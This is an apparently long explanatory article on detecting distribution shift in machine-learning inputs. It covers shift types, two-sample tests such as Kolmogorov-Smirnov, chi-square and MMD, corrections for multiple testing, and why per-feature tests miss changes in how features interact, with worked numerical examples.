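# Detecting distribution shift in high-dimensional data: two-sample tests, divergences and embeddings

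## What is distribution shift, and what would count as detecting it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a machine learning model and the data the model receives in use. Developers train a model on examples that pair an input, such as a chest X-ray or a row of customer data, with a label, the correct answer. They then deploy the model, or put it to work, on new inputs that nobody has labeled yet. The accuracy they measured beforehand carries over only if the new data resemble the old, and often they do not. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained an image classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and ran it on another with the same classes. Accuracy fell from 98% to 84%.

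The direct way to detect such a fall is to compare predictions with labels, but labels tend to arrive late or never. A bank, for example, may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes the charge, and of a loan default only months after it lent the money (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) write that medical labels are often delayed, costly or unavailable after deployment. They also cite a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. Inputs are available immediately, so monitoring usually starts with them.

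Detecting distribution shift means comparing two sets of data to judge whether they came from the same distribution, that is, the same assignment of probabilities to possible inputs. The reference sample represents the data on which the developers trained or validated the model. The current sample is a batch or time window of inputs that the deployed model has received, such as last week's. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists detecting drift (shift over time) among practitioners' difficulties, along with a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods.

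### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for an input and y for its label. A full description of the data gives the probability of each input together with its label, p(x, y), and this splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input. The usual names for types of shift depend on which factor changes and which stays fixed.

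In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images differ in brightness and contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a hypothetical pneumonia classifier trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. During an outbreak, pneumonia becomes more common, but the X-ray of a patient who has it looks much as before.

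In concept shift, also known as concept drift, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on chest X-rays, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. For example, *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) tests for "covariate shift" by checking only whether p(x) has changed, regardless of whether p(y|x) has changed too. A test on inputs alone can only detect changes in p(x).

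A test on inputs alone therefore cannot detect a change in p(y|x) that leaves p(x) as it was. The two samples of inputs come from the same distribution, so collecting more inputs does not help. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) used 20 artificial data streams in five families, built so that the rule linking features to class changed while the distribution of the features did not. Chi-square tests and divergences on one feature at a time detected nothing in four of the families, and detected the change in the fifth only because of an artefact of the program that generated the data. Kernel and projection methods detected the change in all five, but their inputs included the class label.

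Label shift is easier to detect without labels, because a change in the mix of classes normally changes the mix of inputs too. Lipton and colleagues prove that the distribution of a classifier's predictions changes exactly when the distribution of labels does, provided that p(x|y) is fixed, every class in the new data also occurred in training, and the classifier separates the classes well enough (technically, its confusion matrix is invertible). One could therefore monitor the predictions alone. However, this depends heavily on the assumption that p(x|y) is fixed. A jump in predicted pneumonia from 0.1% to 5% could also come from a new X-ray machine that makes healthy lungs look ill.

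Leest and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. A drop in recorded activity may mean that people are listening less, so more of them will leave. It may also mean that a failed database join has filled the activity column with zeros while customers behave as before. The inputs can look alike in both cases, so detecting a shift is not enough to identify its cause.

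### Marginal and joint distributions

An input usually consists of many features, such as the columns of a table or the pixels of an image. A feature's marginal distribution is the distribution of that feature alone. The joint distribution is the distribution of all the features together, including how they depend on one another.

The joint distribution of a set of features can change while every marginal distribution stays the same. Suppose a table of payments has one column for country and one for currency, and a software fault shuffles the currency column, so that each row gets the currency of some other row. Every country and every currency still occurs exactly as often as before, so both marginal distributions are unchanged, but many rows now pair a country with the wrong currency, such as Japan with Swedish kronor. A change in how features depend on one another is an interaction change,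 and a pure interaction change, like this one, leaves every marginal distribution as it was. The smallest example, the four-cell one in the next section, has two yes/no features, each "yes" half the time, that agree 90% of the time in the reference data and disagree 90% of the time in the current data.

### How a two-sample test reaches a decision

Two samples from the same distribution will differ by chance. A two-sample test is a rule for deciding whether the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

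The test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that both samples came from the same distribution. The analyst then picks a statistic, a number computed from the two samples that tends to be larger when the distributions differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is at or below a level fixed in advance, commonly 5%, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and reports a shift.

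The p-value from a two-sample test is a probability of data given the hypothesis that both samples came from the same distribution. It is easily misread as the probability that they did, which is how the lecture notes of Wong (2022), *Distribution shift*, introduce these tests. Calculating that probability would require a prior view of how often shifts happen.

The level fixed in advance is the false alarm rate, the probability that the test reports a shift when there is none. A team that runs a 5% test every day on unshifted data should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Power is the probability that the test detects a real shift, and it depends on the size of the shift and the amount of data. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, works out a simple case that compares one sample with a known standard. If a coin lands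 heads 60% of the time, a 5% test for fairness based on 100 tosses will detect the bias with probability 0.46. So a test that finds no shift may just have had too little data.

Computing a p-value requires knowing the statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis. Some statistics have a formula for this, but the permutation test works for any statistic. If both samples came from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "current" are arbitrary, so one can shuffle them many times, recompute the statistic each time, and count how often it is at least as extreme as the original value.

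Suppose four reference images have average brightness 11, 12, 14 and 15, and four current images have 13, 16, 18 and 19. The means are 13 and 16.5, so the statistic, the absolute difference in means, is 3.5. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight images count as current, and in 8 of them, including the actual one, the difference is 3.5 or more. The p-value is therefore 8/70, or 0.11, and a test at the 5% level does not detect a shift. With samples this small, the test has very low power because it can detect a shift only if every current image is brighter than every reference image, or every one is darker (p = 2/70, or 0.03).

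With 100 images in each sample there are about 9 × 10^58 arrangements, so in practice one draws a random selection of shuffles. If b out of m shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). For example, if 12 of 999 shuffles reach the observed value, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) gives the reason for adding 1 in its title. Without the 1, the p-value would be exactly zero whenever none of the shuffles drawn reached the observed value. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the guarantee on false alarms fails without this correction.

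The guarantee also requires the observations to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that their order carries no information. Consecutive frames from one camera violate this, because neighbouring frames resemble each other even when the distribution has not shifted.

### A divergence is a quantity, a test is a decision rule

A divergence is a number that is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Examples include the Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergences. A divergence measures a difference but includes no rule for deciding whether a shift has occurred, so it is not an alternative to a statistical test such as Kolmogorov-Smirnov, although the two are often presented that way. An estimate from finite samples is almost always above zero, even when the distributions are equal, so the value alone does not show whether anything has changed.

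A measure of the difference between two samples becomes a test when it has a calibrated threshold, an alarm level set from how the measure behaves when there is no shift. Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a classifier, then shuffle the sample tags on held-out data and recompute the estimate after each shuffle. They calculate a p-value as (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that give an estimate at least as large as the original. When the test compares inputs, this procedure keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level.

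The population stability index (PSI) is a divergence common in industry. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 counts as little change and one of 0.25 or more as a significant change. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that these cut-offs have no statistical justification, since the error rates they produce depend on the number of categories and the sample sizes. Ba recommends calibrating the cut-offs with a result from Yurdakul and Naranjo. With n reference inputs, m current inputs and r categories, PSI · nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom when there is no shift.

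For ten categories and 200 inputs in each sample, that formula gives a threshold of about 0.17 for a 5% false alarm rate, and the customary threshold of 0.10 would give a false alarm roughly 35% of the time. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, the 5% threshold drops to about 0.0034, so an analyst who uses 0.10 will ignore values up to almost thirty times that threshold.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which most writers introduce as a test, is a distance between distributions, computed from a similarity function called a kernel. Ginsberg notes that it needs a permutation step before it controls false alarms. Its raw values aren't comparable across kernels, so *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) compares kernels by the power of a permutation test at a fixed level. The difference between a "test" and a "divergence" is therefore partly whether the statistic has been calibrated to control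 false alarms. Methods also differ in which changes they respond to, and calibration can't fix that. A statistic that ignores interactions between variables will miss changes in those interactions, even with a perfectly calibrated threshold. A low p-value also doesn't show that a shift harms the model's predictions.

### Whole samples and single inputs

Comparing two samples is a different task from flagging a single unusual input, which is called outlier, anomaly or out-of-distribution detection. In *Failing Loudly*, an influential comparison of shift detectors, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note that shift detection reduces to anomaly detection when only one new example is available. They add that their framework cannot decide whether a given input is out of distribution.

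Detecting a shift in a batch and flagging single unusual inputs are separate tasks, and neither can replace the other. If a photo service goes from half dogs and half cats to 90% dogs, the distribution has shifted a great deal, even though no single photograph is unusual. A single corrupted image among ten thousand should be flagged, but it will barely change any statistic computed on the whole batch. One can average the single-input scores over a sample and test whether the average has changed. Ginsberg regards this as a valid test, but expects it to have little power when the new data lie close to the old.

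Almansour and Tonguz tried both approaches on their aerial photographs. Among the methods for whole windows, a Cramér-von Mises test on the network's internal features had consistently high detection rates with as few as 16 images, while a detector based on Hellinger distance needed larger windows. The scores for single images separated the two collections only moderately. Given one familiar and one shifted image at random, they would rank the pair correctly 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection rates and ranking accuracy measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. We would expect windows to have some advantage, because weak evidence from each of sixteen images can add up to strong evidence, but the test has to wait for all sixteen. The methods in the following sections all compare whole samples.

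### What "high-dimensional" means

The dimension of an input is the number of values that describe it. A row from a business table might have 200 values. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its dimension is 3,072. Text usually reaches a monitoring system as an embedding, a vector that a trained network (the encoder) computes from it, often with 768 values.

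Rabanser and colleagues call two-sample testing a mature science for single features, but they found no established best practice for data such as images. They also cite work showing that the power of kernel tests can decay badly as dimension grows. The number of possible relationships between features may be part of the reason. Two hundred columns form 19,900 pairs, and the 3,072 values of the small image form about 4.7 million, before counting dependence among three or more features. If the 200 columns held only yes/no answers, there would be about 1.6 × 10^60 possible rows, so even a table with a billion rows would leave almost all of the joint distribution unobserved.

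## Why do tests on one feature at a time miss changed interactions?

Because so much of the joint distribution goes unobserved, monitoring systems often test each feature separately, with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test for numerical features and the chi-square test for categorical ones. Used this way, both tests compare only marginal distributions. If the interactions between features change but each feature's own distribution stays the same, these tests can't detect the change, however much data is collected.

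### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The KS test compares two cumulative curves. For any value x, let F(x) be the fraction of the reference sample at or below x, and G(x) the same fraction of the current sample. The statistic is the largest gap between the curves:

D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

With n reference inputs and m current inputs, the test reports a shift at false alarm rate α if

D > c(α) · √((n + m)/(nm)), where c(α) = √(−ln(α/2)/2)

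For a 5% false alarm rate, c is 1.36, so the test flags a shift between two samples of 100 only if their curves are more than 0.19 apart at some point.

The eight images in the permutation example had brightness 11, 12, 14 and 15 in the reference sample and 13, 16, 18 and 19 in the current one. At a brightness of 15, the reference curve has reached 1 and the current curve only 1/4, so D = 0.75. The formula above is an approximation for large samples, but with eight images we can count the arrangements. A gap of 0.75 or more occurs in 16 of the 70, so the p-value is 0.23. The difference in means gave a p-value of 0.11 on the same images. The KS test responds to changes in spread and shape as well as in the mean, but it has somewhat less power to detect a change in the mean alone.

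D depends only on the order of the values, so it doesn't change if a column in both samples is converted from dollars to cents or replaced by its logarithm. A single formula therefore works for every continuous feature, including numbers that a trained network computes from an image. According to the documentation of DataEval, a tool for checking datasets, the test is less sensitive to changes in the tails of a distribution, and very large samples can lead to false alarms. Wong considers the test one of the most useful and general available, but only for one-dimensional data.

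### The chi-square test of homogeneity

For categories, one makes a table with a row for each sample and a column for each category. If the samples come from the same distribution, each category should have about the same share of both rows. The expected count in a cell is therefore

E = (row total × column total) / grand total

and the statistic adds up the squared differences between observed counts O and expected counts E, each divided by the expected count:

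χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

If there is no shift, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom for two samples and k categories. The approximation is poor when expected counts are small, and Lumen Learning's *Key Concepts* gives the usual rule that they should all be at least 5.

Suppose 50 of 100 reference customers and 65 of 100 current customers have a mobile contract. The expected counts in each sample are 57.5 with a contract and 42.5 without, so χ² is 4.6. This exceeds 3.84, the 5% threshold for one degree of freedom, so the test detects a shift.

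### The four-cell example

The four-cell example has two yes/no features. With 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", the probabilities of the four combinations are:

| First and second feature | Reference | Current |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 01 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The first feature is "yes" with probability 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50 in the reference data and 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 in the current data. The second feature is also "yes" with probability 0.50 in both. But the two features agree 90% of the time in the reference data and only 10% of the time in the current data.

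A changed interaction could greatly affect a model's output. For example, if the first feature records whether a foreign bank issued a payment card, and the second records whether the buyer wants the goods sent abroad, a fraud model might flag payments where the two don't match. After the change, it would flag 90% of payments instead of 10%.

A chi-square test on either feature compares one 50/50 distribution with another. It will flag a shift about 5% of the time, the same rate as if nothing had changed, whether there are a hundred rows or a million.

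The test detects the change when it treats the four combinations as four categories. If each sample has 100 rows and the counts match the probabilities exactly, the counts are 45, 5, 5 and 45 in the reference sample and 5, 45, 45 and 5 in the current one. Each column of the table adds up to 50, so every expected count is 25. Each of the eight cells contributes 20²/25 = 16, so χ² = 128. The 5% threshold for three degrees of freedom is 7.8, and the p-value is around 10⁻²⁷. Even with 20 rows in each sample, the fewest that give expected counts of 5, χ² would be 25.6. *Privacy-preserving chi-squared test of independence for small samples* uses the same layout in genetics, with patients and controls as the rows and the four combinations of two gene variants as the columns.

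A team that already suspected this interaction could add a column recording whether the two features agree, but without that suspicion it is hard to know which column to add. The share of "yes" values in this column would drop from 90% to 10%, and an ordinary test on it would also give a χ² of 128.

### The same change in continuous features

Tests on single numerical features can miss the same kind of change. Suppose two features each follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation changes from 0.8 to −0.8. On a scatter plot, the points form a narrow band that rises from left to right in the reference data and falls in the current data. Each feature's own distribution is unchanged, so a KS test on either one flags a shift only at its false alarm rate. Splitting both features at zero nearly reproduces the four-cell example, because they have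 the same sign about 80% of the time in the reference data and about 20% in the current data.

The change does appear along a diagonal, in the sum of the two features. The sum has variance 2 + 2ρ, where ρ is their correlation, so the variance falls from 3.6 to 0.4. The true gap between the cumulative curves of the sum is about 0.24, above the KS threshold of 0.19 for samples of 100.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift detection, notes that KS tests on separate features ignore drift that affects only correlations. It suggests testing random projections, which are randomly weighted sums of the features, as one remedy. This works less well when the drift involves only a few features. If the correlation between two of 200 otherwise uncorrelated features changes from 0.8 to −0.8, the variance of a randomly weighted sum typically changes by only about 1%,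 because those two features have little weight in it.

### Correcting for many tests

A team that tests 200 unshifted features at the 5% level should expect about ten false alarms each time. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99.99%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the false alarm rate by the number of tests, so 0.05 over 200 features becomes 0.00025 for each. The probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 200 × 0.00025 = 0.05. This bound holds however the features depend on one another, so if only the interactions change and each feature keeps the same distribution, the corrected tests will flag the change at most 5% of the time.

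The correction reduces power, and Pullu and colleagues write that power falls rapidly as the number of features grows. In the KS test's threshold formula, a significance level of 0.00025 raises c from 1.36 to 2.12, so the threshold for two samples of 100 rises from 0.19 to 0.30. If a normally distributed feature's mean moves by half a standard deviation, the true gap is about 0.20, just above the first threshold and far below the second. Lowering the threshold to 0.19 again would take 2.4 times as much data. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image it would take 3.2 times as much, so the extra data needed grows quite slowly once there are many features. The correction is more wasteful when features are strongly correlated, because the true false alarm rate can then be well below 5%.

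A less strict alternative to Bonferroni is to control the false discovery rate instead of the chance of any false alarm. This rate is the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported features. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05/200, and reports the features with the k smallest p-values.

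Suppose eight of the 200 features have p-values of 0.001 and the others are all above 0.05. Bonferroni reports none of them, because 0.001 is greater than 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reports all eight, because 0.001 is less than 8 × 0.00025 = 0.002. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways. Because it uses the same p-values, it can't detect an interaction change that they don't reflect.

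### Why not test every combination?

The chi-square test on four cells worked because there were only two features. With 200 features there are 19,900 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction allows each pair a false alarm rate of about 0.0000025. This raises the χ² threshold from 7.8 to about 29, but a change as drastic as the one in the four-cell example would still be easy to detect, because its statistic is 128. Searching all the pairs is a reasonable way to find strong changes in how two features interact, though weaker changes will need more data.

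Some changes don't appear in any pair of features. Suppose three yes/no features are recorded, and every row has an even number of yeses in the reference data and an odd number in the current data, with the permitted combinations equally likely. In both samples, each feature is then split 50/50 and any two are independent, so tests on pairs can't detect the change, even though no row in one sample could have occurred in the other. Among 200 features there are 1,313,400 sets of three, and a change might involve four or more features.

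One could instead run a single chi-square test on all the features together, but the number of cells in its table grows exponentially with the number of features. Twenty yes/no features have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If these were equally likely, an expected count of 5 per cell would require more than five million rows in each sample. With 10,000 rows in each, at least 98% of the cells would be empty, and most of the others would hold a single row. Real data are less evenly spread, which raises the expected counts for common combinations but lowers them for rare ones.

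Numerical features must first go into bins, and ten bins for each of six features already make a million cells. Lopes, Reid and Hobson (2007) point out in *The two-dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* that high-dimensional space is mostly empty, so tests based on bins are effective only with very large datasets.

### Why the KS test does not extend naturally

The KS test does not extend directly to many features at once, though it would be useful there because it needs no bins. The test relies on putting values in order, and points with two or more coordinates have no single order. For example, sorting by age puts a 30-year-old who earns $80,000 before a 50-year-old who earns $40,000, but sorting by income reverses them.

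With one feature, it makes no difference whether you sort the values in ascending or descending order, because the fraction above a value is one minus the fraction at or below it. With d features, Lopes and colleagues count 2^d − 1 independent ways to define a cumulative curve, which is over a million for 20 features.

One solution is to choose a single direction. In *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance*, Jacobs and Phillips (2025) take a point z and compute the fraction of each sample that is at or below z in every feature. The distance is the largest difference between the two fractions over all z. This distance responds to interactions. In the four-cell example, the fraction at 00 falls from 0.45 to 0.05, so the distance is 0.40. In the version with correlated normal features, it is about 0.30.

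The main obstacle is computation. An earlier test by Peacock, for two features, uses every quadrant that can be formed from the data's coordinates, which is 4n² quadrants for n points. Lopes and colleagues estimated that a brute-force version would take more than seven years for about a million points on an idealised 4 GHz processor. They estimated about four minutes for a shortcut by Fasano and Franceschini, which uses only quadrants centred on data points. But Jacobs and Phillips show that adding or removing a single data point can substantially change the shortcut's result, so no sample size guarantees an accurate estimate.

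*Accelerated Computation of a High Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* (Hagen, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) extends the Fasano and Franceschini approach to d features. The computation required is proportional to 2^d · N² for N points, so each added feature doubles it. The fastest of the paper's approximations counts the points in spheres around d + 1 corners of the data, which requires computation proportional to (d + 1) · N log N. It is faster because it compares different regions from the exact test, so its result can differ from the exact distance.

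Jacobs and Phillips approximate the distance they define, to within a chosen error, in time nearly proportional to the sample size for up to four features. They show that matching this speed with more than four would contradict a widely held conjecture in computer science. Their method therefore suits a table with a few important columns, but not one with 200 important columns.

Averaging one-feature results takes much less computation, but it again misses changes in how features interact. Lopes and colleagues found that ROOT, a data analysis package used in particle physics, calculated its two-dimensional "KS test" by averaging the probabilities from two one-dimensional tests. They note that this test would fail completely on two samples with the same x values and y values that are nearly permutations of each other. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024) describes a similar statistic, the mean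 KS, which averages D over all the features. It depends only on the marginal distributions, so it should not respond directly to correlations, according to the paper.

### Simulated correlation changes

Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026) tested the difference in *Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data*. They developed a method for checking suspected changes in machine data and first tried it on simulated, normally distributed data with 2 to 25 variables. They compared 200 observations before each change with 200 after it, and ran each simulation 100 times.

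Some of the statistics measured changes in one variable at a time, using location, scale, shape and two distances between distributions, and the method took the largest change across the variables. Another statistic took the largest change in rank correlation across all pairs of variables. In the first correlation experiment, the correlation of one pair rose from 0 to 0.9. The correlation statistic detected this change every time, while the single-variable statistics never did.

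In the second experiment, the correlation rose only to 0.5. With three or more variables, two other pairs also changed slightly in both experiments. For this weaker change, the table gives the percentage of simulations in which each method reported a change. The last two columns are for a separate likelihood-ratio test, which compared the mean and variance of each variable. It reported a change if any p-value was below 0.05, without correcting for the number of variables.

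| Variables | Single-variable statistics | Correlation statistic | Uncorrected test | Uncorrected test, no change in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 12% | 10% |
| 3 | 0% | 96% | 16% | 22% |
| 5 | 0% | 97% | 14% | 24% |
| 10 | 0% | 78% | 38% | 44% |
| 25 | 0% | 43% | 82% | 76% |

The correlation statistic lost power as the number of variables grew. Twenty-five variables form 300 pairs, and the largest chance difference among them tends to be bigger than the chance difference in a single pair, so a real change is harder to detect.

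With 25 variables, the uncorrected test reported a change almost as often in simulations where nothing had changed (76%) as in those where something had (82%). Its alarms came from running 25 tests at the 5% level, which should give at least one false alarm 72% of the time if the variables are independent.

The single-variable statistics gave no alarms, although a test at the 5% level should give some false ones. The method also gave none in any of the simulations of unchanged normal data, so its thresholds must have been stricter than 5%. One likely reason is that it set them by comparing two halves of the earlier window, and these smaller samples differ more by chance. A less strict threshold would have produced some alarms in the single-variable column, but those would also have been false.

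### When tests on single features work well

Many real shifts do change single features, as when a sensor drifts, a supplier starts recording weights in pounds, or a page stops sending one field. Tests on single features suit these cases because they run quickly (a KS test only has to sort the values) and don't dilute a change in one column by mixing it with 199 others. In the same simulations, the uncorrected test detected every change in mean or scale, although its false alarm rate makes that less impressive. When Pullu and colleagues added noise to every image in a sample, KS tests on separate pixels typically detected it with 50 images, while a kernel test on whole images needed 1,000.

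Tests on single features also identify which feature changed. Witulska and colleagues applied their method to 18 process variables from a natural gas compressor that had developed a fault. When the damage began, the scale of one variable changed more than three times as much, by their measure, as that of any other. They concluded that engineers should look first at the component associated with that variable. A test on all the variables together might have detected the change just as well, but would not by itself have shown which variable changed most.

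A list of changed features is less useful when it is long. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) examines fraud data in which 54% to 70% of 376 features changed in each of four later time windows, with no significant drop in the model's performance. A team monitoring that model would have had at least 202 features to investigate in every window, and still wouldn't have known whether the relationships between the features had changed.

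## Can kernel and distance tests see the joint distribution when there are many features?

Kernel and distance tests compare whole rows instead of single columns. In principle, they can detect any change in the joint distribution without binning the data or searching through combinations of features. But their power to detect changes in how features interact falls quickly as unrelated features are added. With the usual settings, a kernel test needs about 15 rows in each sample to detect the change in the four-cell example, but about 1,500 if the table also contains fifty features that don't change.

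### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) scores the similarity of two rows with a kernel. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2γ²))

Here ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between rows x and y. Identical rows have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as rows move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how fast it falls. Two rows a distance γ apart have a similarity of 0.61.

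If both samples come from the same distribution, a reference row should resemble a current row as much, on average, as it resembles another reference row. Squared MMD measures the departure from this:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

E stands for an average, X and X′ are independent reference rows, and Y and Y′ are independent current rows. To estimate MMD² from n reference rows and m current rows, one replaces each term with the average over the pairs available:

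[1/(n(n − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out each row's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would push the estimate upwards. Without these terms the estimate is unbiased, so on unshifted data it scatters around zero and is often slightly negative.

The bandwidth γ is usually set by the median rule, as the median distance between all pairs of rows in the pooled sample. A much smaller bandwidth makes almost every pair look completely different, and a much larger one makes almost every pair look the same. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) calls the rule a heuristic because no theory explained when it is a good choice.

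The median distance between pairs of brightness values is 3 for the eight images in the permutation example. With γ = 3, the average similarity is 0.719 among reference images, 0.557 among current images and 0.492 between the samples, so the estimate of MMD² is about 0.29. Of the 70 possible arrangements, 8 give an estimate at least this large, so the p-value is 0.11, the same as for the difference in means.

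In the four-cell example, the median distance between two rows is 1, so the kernel is exp(−distance²/2). The squared distance is 0, 1 or 2, which gives similarities of 1, 0.607 and 0.368. Two reference rows are identical 41% of the time, differ in one feature 18% of the time and differ in both 41% of the time, for an average similarity of 0.6700. Two current rows have the same average. A reference row and a current row differ in exactly one feature 82% of the time, and their average similarity is 0.6205. MMD² is therefore 0.6700 + 0.6700 − 2 × 0.6205, or about 0.099, although neither feature's own distribution has changed.

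### Why the Gaussian kernel can detect any change

A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The linear kernel, which sums the products of two rows' values, is not characteristic. Its MMD² is the squared distance between the two samples' means, which is zero in the four-cell example.

The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and a formula that Reddi and colleagues prove for kernels of its type shows why:

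MMD² = ∫ s(w) |Φ_P(w) − Φ_Q(w)|² dw

Each w lists one frequency per feature and defines two waves, cos(w·x) and sin(w·x). Φ_P(w) contains the averages of these waves over the reference distribution P, and Φ_Q(w) contains their averages over the current distribution Q. The weight s(w) is a bell curve that is positive at every w, so MMD can be zero only if the averages match for all waves. Together, these averages determine a distribution completely, so P and Q must then be equal.

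Some of the waves respond to interactions. In the four-cell example, cos(πx₁ + πx₂) equals 1 when the two features agree and −1 when they disagree. Its average falls from 0.8 in the reference data to −0.8 in the current data.

### Random Fourier features

Comparing every pair of rows takes a lot of computation. Two samples of 10,000 rows each form about 200 million pairs, and the permutation test adds to the work. Gao and Shao (2021), in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, give the test's computation as proportional to (n + m)² · p · B, for samples of n and m rows, p features and B shuffles.

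Random Fourier features use the formula with waves to avoid comparing pairs of rows. The method draws, say, 500 lists of frequencies at random from s(w). For the Gaussian kernel, each frequency comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/γ. The method then computes the 500 cosines and 500 sines for every row and averages each of them within each sample. For each list, it adds the squared difference between the two samples' cosine averages to the squared difference between their sine averages. The mean of these 500 totals approximates MMD². This takes 20 million wave values instead of 200 million similarities, and doubling the number of rows only doubles the work.

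However, a finite set of waves no longer covers every possible change. Two distributions could differ while the 500 chosen pairs of averages agree, and the randomness of the draw can hide a small difference. Other shortcuts lose power too. In *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015), versions of MMD that took less computation were less likely to detect a change in means.

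### Energy distance and nearest-neighbour graphs

Energy distance replaces similarities with distances and needs no bandwidth:

ED = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Energy distance (ED) is positive when rows from different samples lie further apart than rows from the same sample. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019) explain in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* that earlier work proved ED and MMD equivalent, in the sense that a suitable distance always defines a matching kernel. With straight-line distance, ED is zero only when the distributions are equal.

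The energy distance in the four-cell example is 0.375, but it is exactly zero if distance is instead measured by adding up the absolute differences in each feature (city-block distance). Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, point out that the energy distance then becomes a sum of energy distances for single features, so it depends only on the marginal distributions.

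Nearest-neighbour tests use only the order of the distances. One such test pools the two samples, finds each row's nearest neighbour, and counts how often the two rows come from the same sample. If there is no shift and the samples are equally large, this happens about half the time. The related Friedman-Rafsky test joins all the rows into a tree with the shortest possible total length and counts the links between the two samples. A shift tends to reduce this count.

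With only the two features of the four-cell example, a row's nearest neighbour is normally an identical row, with ties broken at random. If a reference row's features agree, its nearest neighbour is also a reference row 90% of the time, because such rows are nine times as common in the reference data as in the other sample. Across all reference rows the figure is 82%, far above the 50% expected without a shift.

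### The same change among fifty other features

Suppose the table has fifty more yes/no columns, each filled by independent fair coin flips in both samples. Two rows now typically differ in half of the 52 columns, so the median rule sets the squared bandwidth to 26. The first two features change as much as before, but MMD² falls from 0.099 to about 0.00014 and the energy distance from 0.375 to about 0.00125. With 100 rows in each sample, the share of reference rows with a reference neighbour falls from 82% to roughly 55%, a share that could easily occur by chance without any shift.

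A change in a single feature fades much less. The table below compares the interaction change with a rise in one feature's share of "yes" values from 50% to 90%. The last column gives a large-sample approximation of the number of rows each sample needs for a 5% test to have about an even chance of detecting the change.

| Change | Features | MMD² | Rows needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 2 | 0.099 | 15 |
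| Interaction | 52 | 0.00014 | 1,500 |
| One feature's share | 2 | 0.101 | 15 |
| One feature's share | 52 | 0.0037 | 60 |

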